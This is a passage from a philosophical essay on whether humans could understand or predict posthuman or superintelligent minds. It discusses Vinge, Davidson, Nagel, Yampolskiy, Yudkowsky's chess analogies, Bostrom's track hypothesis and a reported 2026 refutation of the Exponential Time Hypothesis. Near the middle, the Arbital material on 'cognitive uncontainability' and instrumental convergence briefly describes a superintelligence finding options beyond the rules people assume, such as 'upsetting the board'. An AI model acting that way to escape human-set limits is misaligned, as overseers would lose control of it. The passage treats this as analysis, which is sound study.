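His objection suggests that human closure is less complete than the rat's, but a question in familiar words may have an answer that needs unfamiliar concepts. A twelve-year-old can understand Fermat's last theorem, which states that no cube of a positive whole number is the sum of two others, and likewise for all higher powers. Andrew Wiles's proof took more than a hundred pages and relied on mathematics that did not exist in Fermat's time. People eventually developed that mathematics, so the theorem isn't a case of closure,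 but it shows that an answer can be much harder to understand than the question. Nothing guarantees that humans can always develop the concepts an answer needs.

Humans therefore seem likely to be closed to some concepts. The brain evolved to help people survive and get along, and it would be a strange coincidence if it could also form every possible concept. But this may not matter to Vinge's claim. Rats live perfectly well in cities without the concept of prime numbers, even though primes help protect the residents' bank accounts. A defender of the unknowability claim would need to show that the concepts closed to humans govern things people want to know about, and McGinn, Fodor and Nagel were not trying to show that.

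### Whether a wholly alien way of thinking makes sense

Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that nobody can make sense of a wholly alien set of concepts. He treated having a set of concepts as having a language, so a wholly alien set would be a language that nobody could translate into ours, even in part. He asked what could persuade anyone that such a language existed. Suppose some beings exchange radio pulses, and every attempt to translate them fails. As evidence grows that translation is impossible, we have less reason to think the pulses are a language rather than something like engine noise.

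Davidson argued that people have no grasp of truth in a language that is independent of translation. An English speaker explaining when a certain French sentence is true will say that "La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of the French. Davidson therefore thought that if no one could translate the pulses, calling them a language full of true sentences about the world would have no definite meaning.

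An interpreter would not solve the problem. Davidson imagined that English speakers could understand Saturnian and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He asked how the English speakers would know that the Saturnians were translating. The same doubt would apply to an enhanced human who came back to report thoughts that no human language could express.

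Davidson allowed that translation can fail in places, but only if most of it succeeds. An interpreter starts out knowing neither what a stranger means nor what the stranger believes. The interpreter can begin only by assuming that the stranger is right about most ordinary things, for example that it is raining when they are both getting wet.

Nagel thought that this reasoning confused what exists with what people are able to recognize. One of his nine-year-olds could use it to conclude, wrongly, that there is nothing for general relativity to describe. Vinge, replying to the physicist Michael Nielsen, suggested that people might not recognize a superhuman creation as an intelligence and might take it for another force of nature. Davidson would then be right that people had no reason to speak of a language, but one might still exist.

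Davidson's argument is stronger against the claim that people could understand *nothing* posthumans thought. Posthumans who dealt with humans over land or electricity would need to share many beliefs with them, and a translator could start from those. Much of what posthumans thought could still be beyond people, just as someone who overhears two mathematicians at a café may follow everything they say about lunch but nothing about their work. Translation may also work in only one direction. Adults can put everything Nagel's nine-year-olds say into their own language, but the nine-year-olds can't do the reverse. Similarly, a posthuman language might include all of English as its easy part.

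### The case that human thought is general

Hanson based his claim that goldfish lack abstract thought altogether on theories of language, logic and computation. He observed that the best of these theories distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and much more restricted ones. Animals have impressive skills but are restricted systems, while people and computers are general ones. Hanson thought computers could take in almost anything if someone spelled it out in enough detail. He conceded that understanding posthuman minds might require concepts that nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that people couldn't develop them or learn them from an explanation. As an example, he cited how much researchers had learned about quantum computers in just a few years of serious work.

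The theory behind this line goes back to Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers* (1936). Turing described an imaginary machine modelled on a clerk who calculates with a pencil on squared paper. The machine reads one square at a time, and a finite list of rules determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which rule it uses next. Turing proved that a single machine of this kind can imitate any other step by step, given a coded description of it. Computer scientists call such a machine a universal computer. A laptop is universal apart from its limited memory, which is why it can play chess and do accounts without any new parts. Universal computers differ in speed, but with enough time and memory, any of them can run any program that another can.

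Damien Sullivan, the contributor who had trouble believing in an incomprehensible superintelligence, based his argument on the fact that a patient person with a pencil can also follow Turing's rules. People seem to be universal computers, or able to act like them, and he could not see how the universe would pose a problem that such a mind could never comprehend, except why anything exists at all. He thought a more powerful mind would differ from a human one as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with four kilobytes. A difference in kind would be like that between any computer and a wristwatch, and he thought only faith could support a belief in another such gap above humans. His thesis, which he called very vague, was that all undamaged human beings and other thinking creatures "share the same area of comprehensibility", and he added that he might never know if he was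 wrong.

Sullivan also imagined a mind that found every theorem humans have proved obvious from birth. It would start well ahead of humans and explore faster. But dogs probably have some built-in sense of number too, and nobody considers them profound for it. Sullivan suspected that a broad-minded human with enough time could still understand the truths such a mind went on to discover.

In an earlier email, *Re: The Singularity*, Sullivan (1998) wrote that the superhuman minds of science fiction were bigger and faster than human ones but understandable in principle and, eventually, in detail. He granted that the detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time it came, like the work of an old processor trying to break codes that a much newer one changes every day, but insisted that "it would still be understanding". The delay is the weak point of this argument, because understanding that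 comes too late might satisfy a historian but would not help someone who has to decide within days whether to accept a posthuman's offer.

James Ganong, another participant in the debate, compared people facing posthumans to children trying to fathom adults, and concluded that people could say nothing meaningful about posthumans. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Human Speculation on Posthuman Minds & Motives*, drew the opposite lesson, arguing that understanding the adult world is a child's full-time job and that nearly all children succeed. "When they do, we call them adults", he wrote. However, children's brains also grow and reorganize themselves for some twenty years, which in this context is more like enhancement than like help from a teacher. Nagel's nine-year-olds do not develop past that age, however long they study.

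### Following every step

Universal computation guarantees that a person could carry out the steps of any program, but not that they would understand what the steps were for. In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man follows every rule for manipulating Chinese symbols without knowing any Chinese. A human who worked through a posthuman's thoughts with pencil and paper would be in the same position as the man in the room.

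With enough memory attached, the chip in the original analogy is a universal computer, as even a cheap processor from the 1980s would be. If universality were enough for understanding, the chip could already understand *Hamlet*, and the analogy would fail. If it is not enough, then humans' universality does not prove that they could understand posthumans. Sullivan's supporters could reply that the whole system of chip, memory and program understands the play. But then the whole system of person, paper and rules would understand the posthuman, and the person would be only one part of it.

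Language models also do far more arithmetic than a person could follow step by step. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one word or piece of a word. A person doing one per second, without sleeping, would need more than 6,000 years.

Mathematicians already have proofs that they can check but not take in. In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016), Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether the whole numbers can be colored red or blue so that no three numbers that fit the equation *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same color. They used a computer to prove that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The proof takes up about 200 terabytes. Each step is elementary, but a person reading at normal speed would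 need around 250,000 years to finish, and would probably still not know what is special about 7,825. There may be no further reason, in which case nobody is missing anything. But if a posthuman saw a pattern in those steps, a person reading them one by one could easily miss it.

People usually get around their small working memory by grouping things. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon trained one student to repeat strings of random digits for *Acquisition of a memory skill* (1980). Over some twenty months of practice, he went from about seven digits to 79. He was a keen runner, so he turned groups of digits into race times. For example, 3492 became three minutes and 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could repeat only about six.

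Experts understand difficult subjects partly by grouping details into larger units. A chess player sees a castled king where a beginner sees four or five separate pieces, and a physicist can treat a page of equations as a single familiar idea. Working memory's limit of seven or so items is therefore less serious than it sounds, if people can learn the groupings. Sullivan and Hanson have to assume that people always can. McGinn and Fodor gave reasons to doubt this, because a useful grouping is a concept, and a mind may be unable to form some concepts however long it practises.

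Hanson accepted that individuals have limits, but thought that enough people with enough time could understand just about anything important. In his message on incomprehensible minds, he admitted that he had been "seduced by the apparent generality" of human language and computation. In the debate by Finney and colleagues, Sullivan said he had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet companies produce both. This is good evidence that groups can manage things that no member understands, but it is less clear whether anyone then understands the aircraft. Somebody understands each part, and a chief engineer understands in outline how the parts fit together. This is enough for most purposes, but it depends on the aircraft being divisible into parts that one person can understand, and a posthuman design might not be.

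### Vinge's reply

Vinge replied to the comments Hanson had collected that, in his experience, critics had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence, but this group mostly doubted his claim about unknowability. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level thought could understand higher levels at least in a general way. Vinge wrote that he did "not have any killer argument to counter this".

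He had only an intuition and some considerations in its favour. He apologized that several of these depended on assumptions about superhuman minds, in particular that they would resemble large networks of computers. One consideration was that more advanced technology might support styles of thought radically different from human ones, and Hanson granted that this was possible.

Vinge's intuition still favoured the strong version of his claim, but he wrote that over the previous five or ten years he had found a "level-headed view of superhumanity" like Hanson's more and more plausible. He pointed out that the self-aware part of a human mind is probably only a small part of what goes on in it. A superhuman mind might work the same way on a far larger scale. It would coordinate vast amounts of information below the level of awareness, while the self-aware part that made the decisions might be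 no deeper than a person. Such a being would seem a lot like a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who died in 1920, filled notebooks with thousands of results, mostly without proofs, and said that a goddess had shown him formulas in dreams. Other mathematicians could not see how he had found his results, but they could read them, and over the following decades they proved most of them. If posthumans were like Ramanujan, humans would not understand how they made their discoveries but could still study them afterwards. The comparison may overstate human abilities, because Ramanujan's readers had the same kind of brain as he did.

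After the exchange, Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He had little objection to Vinge's milder wording, "qualitatively less understandable", and turned to the question of timing.

### Yampolskiy's attempt at a proof

Two decades later a computer scientist at the University of Louisville tried to supply something like the argument that Vinge had lacked. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that advanced AI systems could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations that were accurate. (He has a separate argument that such systems are unpredictable.)

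One part of his case uses the theory of formal languages, in which a language is a set of strings of symbols. A machine recognizes a language if it can determine whether any given string belongs to the set. For example, a machine with ten internal states and no other memory cannot recognize the language of strings in which every opening bracket has a closing partner, such as (()). It may read anything from zero to ten opening brackets, and at least two of these eleven counts must leave it in the same state, so it cannot determine how many closing brackets should follow. A machine that can also keep a stack of notes can recognize this language but fails on harder ones. Chomsky arranged these machines into a hierarchy, with Turing's machine and its unlimited tape at the top.

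Yampolskiy claimed that in practice humans and superintelligences would belong to different classes of machine. Humans can hold about seven items in short-term memory. A machine that could hold a trillion would seem to them to have infinite memory, and they would fail to understand some of its explanations, just as the ten-state machine fails with brackets.

Human memory does fail in this way. Most people stumble over "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", although its grammar is correct and its words are simple (the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died). With a pencil they can sort it out in a minute, so the hierarchy does not establish the difference in kind that Yampolskiy wants. Strictly speaking, a superintelligence with a trillion memory slots still has a finite number of states, which puts it in the same bottom class as a human without a pencil. If both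 have unlimited paper, they are both in the top class. Yampolskiy conceded that the two would be in the same class "theoretically, given infinite time". He mentioned possible machines that go beyond Turing's, but his argument does not need them, and Vinge did not expect superhumans to compute with infinite numbers either. That leaves a very large difference in memory and speed, which Sullivan had accepted all along.

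Recognizing a language is also a different task from understanding an idea. A short program can check brackets faultlessly without understanding anything.

Another part of the argument concerns how much an explanation must contain. Yampolskiy gave the example of a mortgage system that weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. If it reports all hundred facts and their weights, nobody learns much. If it reports only the two most important, it leaves out 98 others that also contributed, so in his view the explanation isn't accurate. He concluded that no nontrivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable.

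But an explanation can be accurate without being complete. Suppose the system would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $4,000 more and nothing else had changed. That statement is short and exactly true, and most applicants would find it useful. If understanding required a complete explanation, nobody would understand anything. A doctor who attributes a fever to an infection leaves out nearly everything happening in the patient's body.

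Yampolskiy used data compression to argue that some decisions have no short explanation. There are 2^*N* strings of *N* binary digits but only 2^*N* − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits. But the strings that can't be shortened are mostly random, and the world is not random. A superintelligence would succeed by using patterns in the world, just as people do, and a pattern can be described more briefly than by listing all the facts.

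The shorter version could still be far too long for a person. If a superintelligence found a rule that reduced a trillion facts to a billion, it would have discovered something important, but the rule would hardly help a human. No theorem shows that such cases are impossible or that they would be common. Some of the most powerful rules in physics are very short, while useful rules in biology tend to be messier and have more exceptions.

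Yampolskiy argued in earlier work, and again in 2019, that a human mind has a finite number of states, so it can never fully understand a mind that has many more. This holds if understanding something means keeping a copy of each of its states, but people don't normally understand things that way. A schoolchild can understand why there is no largest whole number, even though there are more whole numbers than a brain has states.

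Yampolskiy also suggested that some concepts might require an IQ above 250, which no human has ever scored. But IQ scores rank people against one another and don't measure how hard a concept is, so nobody knows whether such concepts exist. He made a good case that people will often have to accept partial explanations from machines more capable than they are, which is a weaker claim than saying people will understand nothing important.

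### The bat's point of view

Nagel also addressed this question in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). He proposed that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. He chose bats because few people doubt that they have experiences, though many bats find their way by shrieking and listening for the echoes, which is unlike any ordinary human sense. A person can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects by mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. But this would only show Nagel what it would be like for *him* to behave like a bat, when he wanted to know what it is like for the bat.

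Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. In *Human click-based echolocation* (2021), Liam Norman and colleagues taught the skill to blind and sighted volunteers over ten weeks. A person can therefore get a little closer to the bat by practising, so the boundary is less fixed than the essay suggests. But people who learn the skill still echolocate with a human brain, and nobody can say how much their experience resembles the bat's.

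Researchers know a great deal about how the bat uses sound, however hard it is to share the bat's experience. They can measure its calls, work out how small an insect it can detect, and predict that it will call faster as it closes in, up to about 200 times a second. They can do all this without knowing how an echo feels. Nagel ended his essay by hoping for a way to describe the structure of experiences to those who could not have them. He thought that loose comparisons, such as saying red is like the sound of a trumpet, were of little use, but that a person blind from birth might learn something more exact about what seeing is like.

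Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox when he was about a year old, but he became professor of mathematics at Cambridge in 1711 and gave popular lectures on light, color and the rainbow. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Judy Kim and colleagues compared what blind and sighted people know about color. Blind people were less likely to say that bananas are yellow, but they reasoned about color in much the same way as sighted people, even with objects they had never heard of. For instance, both groups thought two bananas were more likely to match in color than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. The blind participants had learned how color works, presumably by talking to people who could see.

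Saunderson learned about colors mostly through conversation with the sighted people he lived among, who spoke his language and had good reason to tell him about colors. A human among posthumans might have no such informants, or might have some who found the subject too tedious to explain.

Bostrom's pleasure-filled universe raises both an intellectual problem and a problem about experience. Someone who knew that posthumans wanted as much pleasure as possible would still have to work out which arrangement of matter produces the most. That is very hard, but an answer could be written down and checked. Knowing how the pleasure would feel poses the same kind of problem as knowing what it is like to be a bat, but Bostrom's predictions about posthuman behaviour do not depend on solving it.

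Vinge's own picture of a posthuman world can be read in the same way. His 1998 reply included a short essay from 1996, *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, in which he imagined a worldwide network of billions of reasoning machines, many of them superhuman. The borders between selves would keep shifting. Large beings would form to work on a complex problem and later break up into "smaller souls", some perhaps of merely human size. He compared this to bacteria, which swap genes across very different types, and to companies, which merge and split while much of their knowledge survives. A reader can follow the description and even draw conclusions from it, such as that losing a contest would not usually mean dying, but would find it much harder to imagine being one of the souls as it merges with the others.

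Leaving out the feeling does make prediction harder. People often guess what others will do by imagining themselves in the same situation. A six-year-old can learn from watching an older brother that teenagers in love spend hours on the phone, but will be surprised when his brother gives up his place on the football team to see more of his girlfriend. An adult who remembers being in love would be less surprised. If posthumans had motives that matched no human feeling, people couldn't predict their behavior this way and would have to learn it by observation, one pattern at a time.

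### Choosing what one cannot imagine

Vinge and Moravec hoped to understand the new world by becoming part of it. The philosopher L. A. Paul examined this sort of choice in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way. Her simple example is tasting durian, a tropical fruit, for the first time. Other experiences also change what people care about. Having a child often does both, so Paul doubted that people can rationally decide whether to have one by the usual method of picturing each future and asking which they would prefer.

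Paul's most extreme case is an invitation to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted, and they tell you that life as a vampire is wonderful but that no human can understand what it is like. You cannot compare the two lives by imagining them, because you cannot imagine being a vampire. You also cannot simply trust your friends' reports that they are happy, because becoming a vampire changes what makes a person happy. Anyone who was bitten might be glad of it afterwards, even someone who had good reason to refuse. Paul suggested that a person may still choose such a change if they value discovering a new way of living enough for its own sake.

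Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa replied in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that people can judge how good an outcome is likely to be without imagining it. They can ask others who have been through it or look at how similar people fared. This works well for parenthood, which billions of people have tried. It would work less well for becoming posthuman. The first person to do so would have nobody to ask, and later ones would have to decide how far to trust the changed minds of those who went before them.

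Paul's problem also arises without any sudden change. The novelist Damien Broderick had defended the wish for an indefinitely long life, and Vinge replied that he could imagine living for a thousand years, or even ten thousand. To live for a million or a billion years, he thought he would have to become something greater, and eventually "something much, much greater". He did not object to that, but noted that "the goal is not quite what it might have seemed in the past".

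## Predicting a smarter mind without matching it

A superintelligence would be harder to predict than a bat because it would be smarter than the person trying to predict it. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof that nobody could predict a superintelligence.

### A proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy defined unpredictability as people's inability to predict, precisely and consistently, which specific actions a system will take to reach its objectives, even if they know its ultimate goals. To prove that a superintelligence would be unpredictable in this sense, he assumed the opposite and looked for a contradiction. His reasoning has five steps:

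1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So the supposition is false, and nobody can predict its decisions.

Step 2 is plausible if people do the predicting with their own brains. Someone who always knew a chess champion's next move could play it. But if the superintelligence is a program, a person with a second copy could run the copy and see each decision in advance. That person would not be any smarter, because the copy would have done the thinking.

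Step 3 has a bigger problem. A ten-year-old who has learned never to lose at noughts and crosses makes decisions in that game as good as any superintelligence's, but is not as smart as one. To make step 3 true, Yampolskiy has to mean *all* of the superintelligence's decisions, in every field. Step 1 then has to cover all of them too, so the most he can conclude is that nobody can predict every decision, though somebody might still predict most of them.

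Whether people could predict a superintelligence also depends on what "smarter" means. If it were only faster than people, like Vinge's weak superhumans, a person given a year might reach the same decision it reached in a minute. That prediction would come far too late to be useful, but because the person is slow, not because of the contradiction in Yampolskiy's proof.

The proof is most convincing when someone tries to predict every move of a better player, especially in a field that is new to people. But a better player's moves can be startling even in an old field. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game people have studied for more than two thousand years. Its 37th move in the second game, which it won, looked like a mistake to expert commentators, and the program had estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at about one in 10,000.

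Yampolskiy wrote that unpredictability limits "better-than-random statistical analysis" but does not make it impossible. He also allowed that people might learn to predict an overall outcome with some statistical certainty, even though they could not predict all the steps leading to it. This concession matters for the unknowability claim because most of what people want to know about the future concerns outcomes.

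Yampolskiy also cited some older results from computer science. Rice's theorem states that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will do some particular thing, such as print a certain word. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that the only way to find out what some programs do is to run them. Both ideas apply to simple programs as well as clever ones, so neither has much to do with intelligence. People can still prove things about a particular program. For example, anyone who reads the code of a program that only adds up grocery bills can see that it will never print *Hamlet*. Yampolskiy himself mentioned work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that they could predict the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible systems by ignoring the small details.

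### Knowing the winner but not the move

Chess players measure their strength with a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each expect half a point. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. A grandmaster rated 2,500 who plays a hundred games against a club player rated 1,700 can therefore expect to score about 99 points.

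A spectator who knows both players' ratings can be confident of the result without understanding the game. Predicting the grandmaster's moves is much harder. If a very good spectator has an even chance of guessing each move, the chance of guessing all 40 of the grandmaster's moves in one game is 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion.

Arbital, an online encyclopedia that was strongest on AI safety, called this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*. It means being unable to predict a smarter agent's moves but still able to predict something about the result. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that as the agent gets better, people become less sure of its next move and surer of how the game will end. Yampolskiy suggested as a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence. That may be roughly right for moves, but it is backwards for results. People can be surprised by either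 result in a close match, but nobody is surprised when a grandmaster beats a club player.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the dangers of AI, showed in October 2008 how being unable to predict a smarter mind's moves differs from plain ignorance. He imagined looking at chess positions and writing down how likely the former world champion Garry Kasparov was to make each legal move. A computer would then choose moves at random using those probabilities, so Yudkowsky's forecast for each turn would be the same for the computer as for Kasparov. Yet he could easily beat the computer and would lose badly to Kasparov.

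Suppose Yudkowsky assigns a total probability of 10% on each turn to moves that appear to lose a piece for nothing. Over 40 moves, the computer will make about four of them, and most will be as bad as they look. Kasparov makes such a move only when he has seen something Yudkowsky has missed. An unexpected move should therefore raise Yudkowsky's estimate of his chances if the computer makes it, and lower it if Kasparov does.

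Arbital's article makes the same comparison between Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, and an imaginary "RandomBlue". It explains that a person's forecasts for single moves and for the whole game can be inconsistent only because people can't work out everything that follows from their beliefs. A perfect reasoner would follow every line of play to the end, and its probabilities for single moves would already contain its forecast for the game. Because people can't do this, they can know something about Kasparov that their guesses about his next move don't reflect.

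### What the spectator has to know

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked what this extra knowledge consists of. He was too weak a chess player to tell a world champion's moves from an ordinary grandmaster's, so he would have guessed the same moves for both. His belief that Kasparov was the better player predicted how the game would end, and the result could prove it wrong.

He compared it to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict a single turn but is confident of arriving. The passenger can be confident even without knowing where in the city the trip starts, but does need to know that the friend wants to get there, drives well enough and knows the roads.

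A reader who commented on the post thought Yudkowsky was making too much of this. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The reader was right that this is not mysterious. Anything that keeps correcting its course towards a goal is easier to predict from its goal than from its actions, and people predict one another this way every day. Encouragingly, the method does not require being smarter than the thing one predicts.

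But predicting a smarter mind does depend on knowing its goal. In chess, the rules define the goal and also limit what a player can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice who cannot imagine all the tricks of a chess program but still knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. Nobody has written down such rules for the real world, so a superintelligence might find an option we had not considered, the equivalent of upsetting the board.

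The outcome is also easier to predict when a superintelligence has no serious rival. If two equally capable superintelligences wanted incompatible things, the formula would give each an expected score of one half, and a spectator could only guess which would prevail. Bostrom thought that even then the principles of economics would make some of their behaviour predictable. For example, each would probably prefer to get what it wanted using fewer resources.

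People can sometimes work out the means without knowing the goal. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge alien machine. Metal pipes would suggest that its makers needed some part to keep its shape, and superconducting cables would suggest that they wanted to move electricity without wasting it, whatever the electricity was for. Very different goals require many of the same things, an idea that writers on AI call instrumental convergence. Curing malaria and building a casino, for example, both take money.

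A correct prediction of the outcome may also be too vague to be useful. "Kasparov wins" is true of an enormous number of final positions, with different pieces left on the board. This matters little to the club player, who cares only about winning or losing. But a family that knew only that a superintelligence would get what it wanted would not know whether they would have somewhere to live.

### Where history might settle

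Bostrom tried to say more than that in 1998 with what he called the track hypothesis. Superintelligences would have the technology to make the world fit their values. People will build the first ones, or become them, so people should be able to influence those values. To predict the world after the singularity, one would then have to work out what the most influential people will value around the time they create a superintelligence.

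Bostrom expected the number of plausible values to be fairly small. Each one defines an "attractor", the state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever is valued. The world would settle into one of these states, just as a marble dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. There would be only a few possible end states, and once history had taken a certain branch, it could reach only one of them. This argument has the same structure as the airport argument, with the whole of history in place of the car.

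The hypothesis requires a superintelligence to keep its basic values, and Bostrom thought that it would. He rejected the idea that any sufficiently intelligent being must "revolt" and adopt a worthier purpose. A mind that wanted to fill the universe with park benches would have no reason to change that goal, because doing so would lead to fewer benches. Bostrom thought such a mind was possible, but found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one.

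Somebody might build a smarter mind by accident. Bostrom allowed for this but treated it as the result of a serious mistake. Engineers now train AI systems on data instead of writing out the systems' goals, so what he considered an exception could become normal. Yampolskiy added that in most real cases people may know a system's overall goal only in abstract terms, such as making the world better. A goal that vague would not be enough to predict what specifically the system would do.

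Another difficulty is that the track hypothesis works better for values that have an end state, at least in principle, and not all values do. If the makers wanted as much pleasure as possible, there is presumably some arrangement of matter that has the most. But many people value freedom, and a superintelligence that wanted people to run their own lives would not steer towards any particular arrangement. From its values, we could predict that people would have choices, but not what they would choose.

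Bostrom's other prediction, that superintelligences would spread through space, does not depend on knowing their makers' values. Almost any large project goes better with more matter and energy, and most matter is far from Earth. Superintelligences with many different goals would therefore have a reason to spread in all directions, and to do so quickly, because arriving sooner leaves more time to use what is there.

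The night sky offers some evidence. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so an expansion at a tenth of the speed of light would cross it in about a million years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old. If superintelligences had often arisen and always spread, we would expect one to have reached us by now. Vinge suggested that other civilizations might be too strange for people to interact with, and Bostrom disagreed. Perhaps nobody has built a superintelligence before us, which would be consistent with Bostrom's prediction. But some civilizations may have been able to spread and stayed home, and a single maker of a superintelligence who valued wilderness could produce another civilization that does the same.

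### What no mind can do

Nielsen instead tried to exclude possibilities. He called it defeatist to conclude, as people often did, that prediction was pointless because anything allowed by the laws of physics would become possible after the singularity. Even if everything physics allows did become possible, people would still have to find out what physics allows, and he thought there was a great deal left to learn.

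His first example was Einstein's special theory of relativity, from 1905. The theory implies, though not obviously, that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past. We have no sign that this is possible and good reasons to think it isn't, so a superintelligence probably couldn't do it either. If it had a base on Mars, it would have to wait at least three minutes for a message from there, and usually longer.

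Nielsen's second example shows that people can discover limits without discovering new physics. In 1982, two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics rules out any device that can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof is short and uses only facts physicists had known since the 1920s, but nobody drew the conclusion for more than fifty years.

Some limits on prediction apply however intelligent the predictor is. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round discs. Every bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five. After twelve bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown by a factor of about 244 million (5^12) and is as large as the discs. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom, so even a superintelligence couldn't predict the thirteenth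 bounce. However, it might not need to. A good pinball player can't predict that bounce either, but keeps the ball in play by watching it and using the flippers.

For computation, Nielsen chose a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A circuit here is a network of simple switches, called gates, that turns a set of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. A computer given the whole circuit can easily work out the answer by going through the gates one at a time. In the succinct version, it gets only a short set of instructions for building the circuit. An instruction such as "double this a hundred times" fits on one line but produces about 10^30 copies. A computer that went through a billion billion gates per second would need about 40,000 years for a circuit of that size.

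A program can find shortcuts for some circuits, but computer scientists have proved that no method for an ordinary computer is fast on all of them. "Fast" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the instructions. This result follows from a 1960s theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have much more time. It applies to any superintelligence that runs on an ordinary computer. Nielsen wrote that quantum computers could not solve the problem efficiently either. Most experts would agree, but the theorem does not cover quantum computers, so that part of his example is an assumption.

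These limits have different grounds, so different things would have to happen for them to fail:

| Supposed limit | Grounds for it | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| No ordinary computer is fast on every case of Succinct Circuit Value | A mathematical proof | An error in the proof |
| No device copies an unknown quantum state | A proof that starts from quantum mechanics | A failure of quantum mechanics |
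| No signal travels faster than light | Relativity and over a century of experiments | New physics |
| Nobody can predict a pinball after about 12 bounces | Chaos and the limits of measurement | A much finer way of measuring |
| The problem 3-SAT takes exponential time | Decades in which nobody found a faster method | A faster method, found in October 2026 |

Yampolskiy quoted an Arbital passage that gives a reason to doubt the middle rows. People in the tenth century had the same kind of brain as people in the twentieth, yet none of them could have foreseen what people would later be able to do. It would therefore be odd if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. This is a fair warning, but physicists have usually kept old limits when they changed their theories. For example, perpetual motion machines remained impossible after Einstein replaced Newton's account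 of gravity.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The last row of the table concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle about true and false statements. A computer gets a list of conditions, each with up to three parts, such as "Ann comes or Bob comes or Carol stays at home", and has to determine whether any guest list satisfies all of them. With *n* people there are 2^*n* possible guest lists, so trying each one soon takes too long. Researchers had found faster methods, but the time each one took still grew by some fixed factor, greater than 1, for every extra person.

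About 25 years ago, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California San Diego proposed that no method could do better than this. Their conjecture is now called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Hundreds of papers have argued that if it is true, other problems must be hard too.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* (2026), the model found the proof on October 16, and the company checked it the next day in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Anthropic announced its own refutation on the same day as OpenAI, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Just before the news, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) asked on the blog *Computational Complexity* when it is plausible that a result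 is optimal.

The new method is faster than exponential methods but still slow. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gave its running time as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*). Taken literally, that formula means each extra guest multiplies the time by about 1.4 when there are 10,000 guests and by about 1.3 when there are a million. The factor keeps falling towards 1, which the hypothesis ruled out, but too slowly to help a caterer in practice. The refutation also leaves open the more famous question of whether P equals NP, which is equivalent to whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time method. Succinct Circuit Value is known to have none.

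The loss to researchers was more immediate. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought around 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look. Anyone who had listed a fast method for 3-SAT among the things a superintelligence could never find would have been wrong before any superintelligence arrived.

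Some limits are not provisional. The events of October did not affect the theorem behind Succinct Circuit Value, because it had been proved rather than assumed. Experts had also known that the hypothesis at issue in October was unproven, as its name indicated, and Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted it for years. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Williams said he felt vindicated, while Paturi's first reaction was surprise. Nielsen had made the same distinction in 1998, when he listed the great unsolved questions about hard problems as work still to do and did not treat the expected answers as known.

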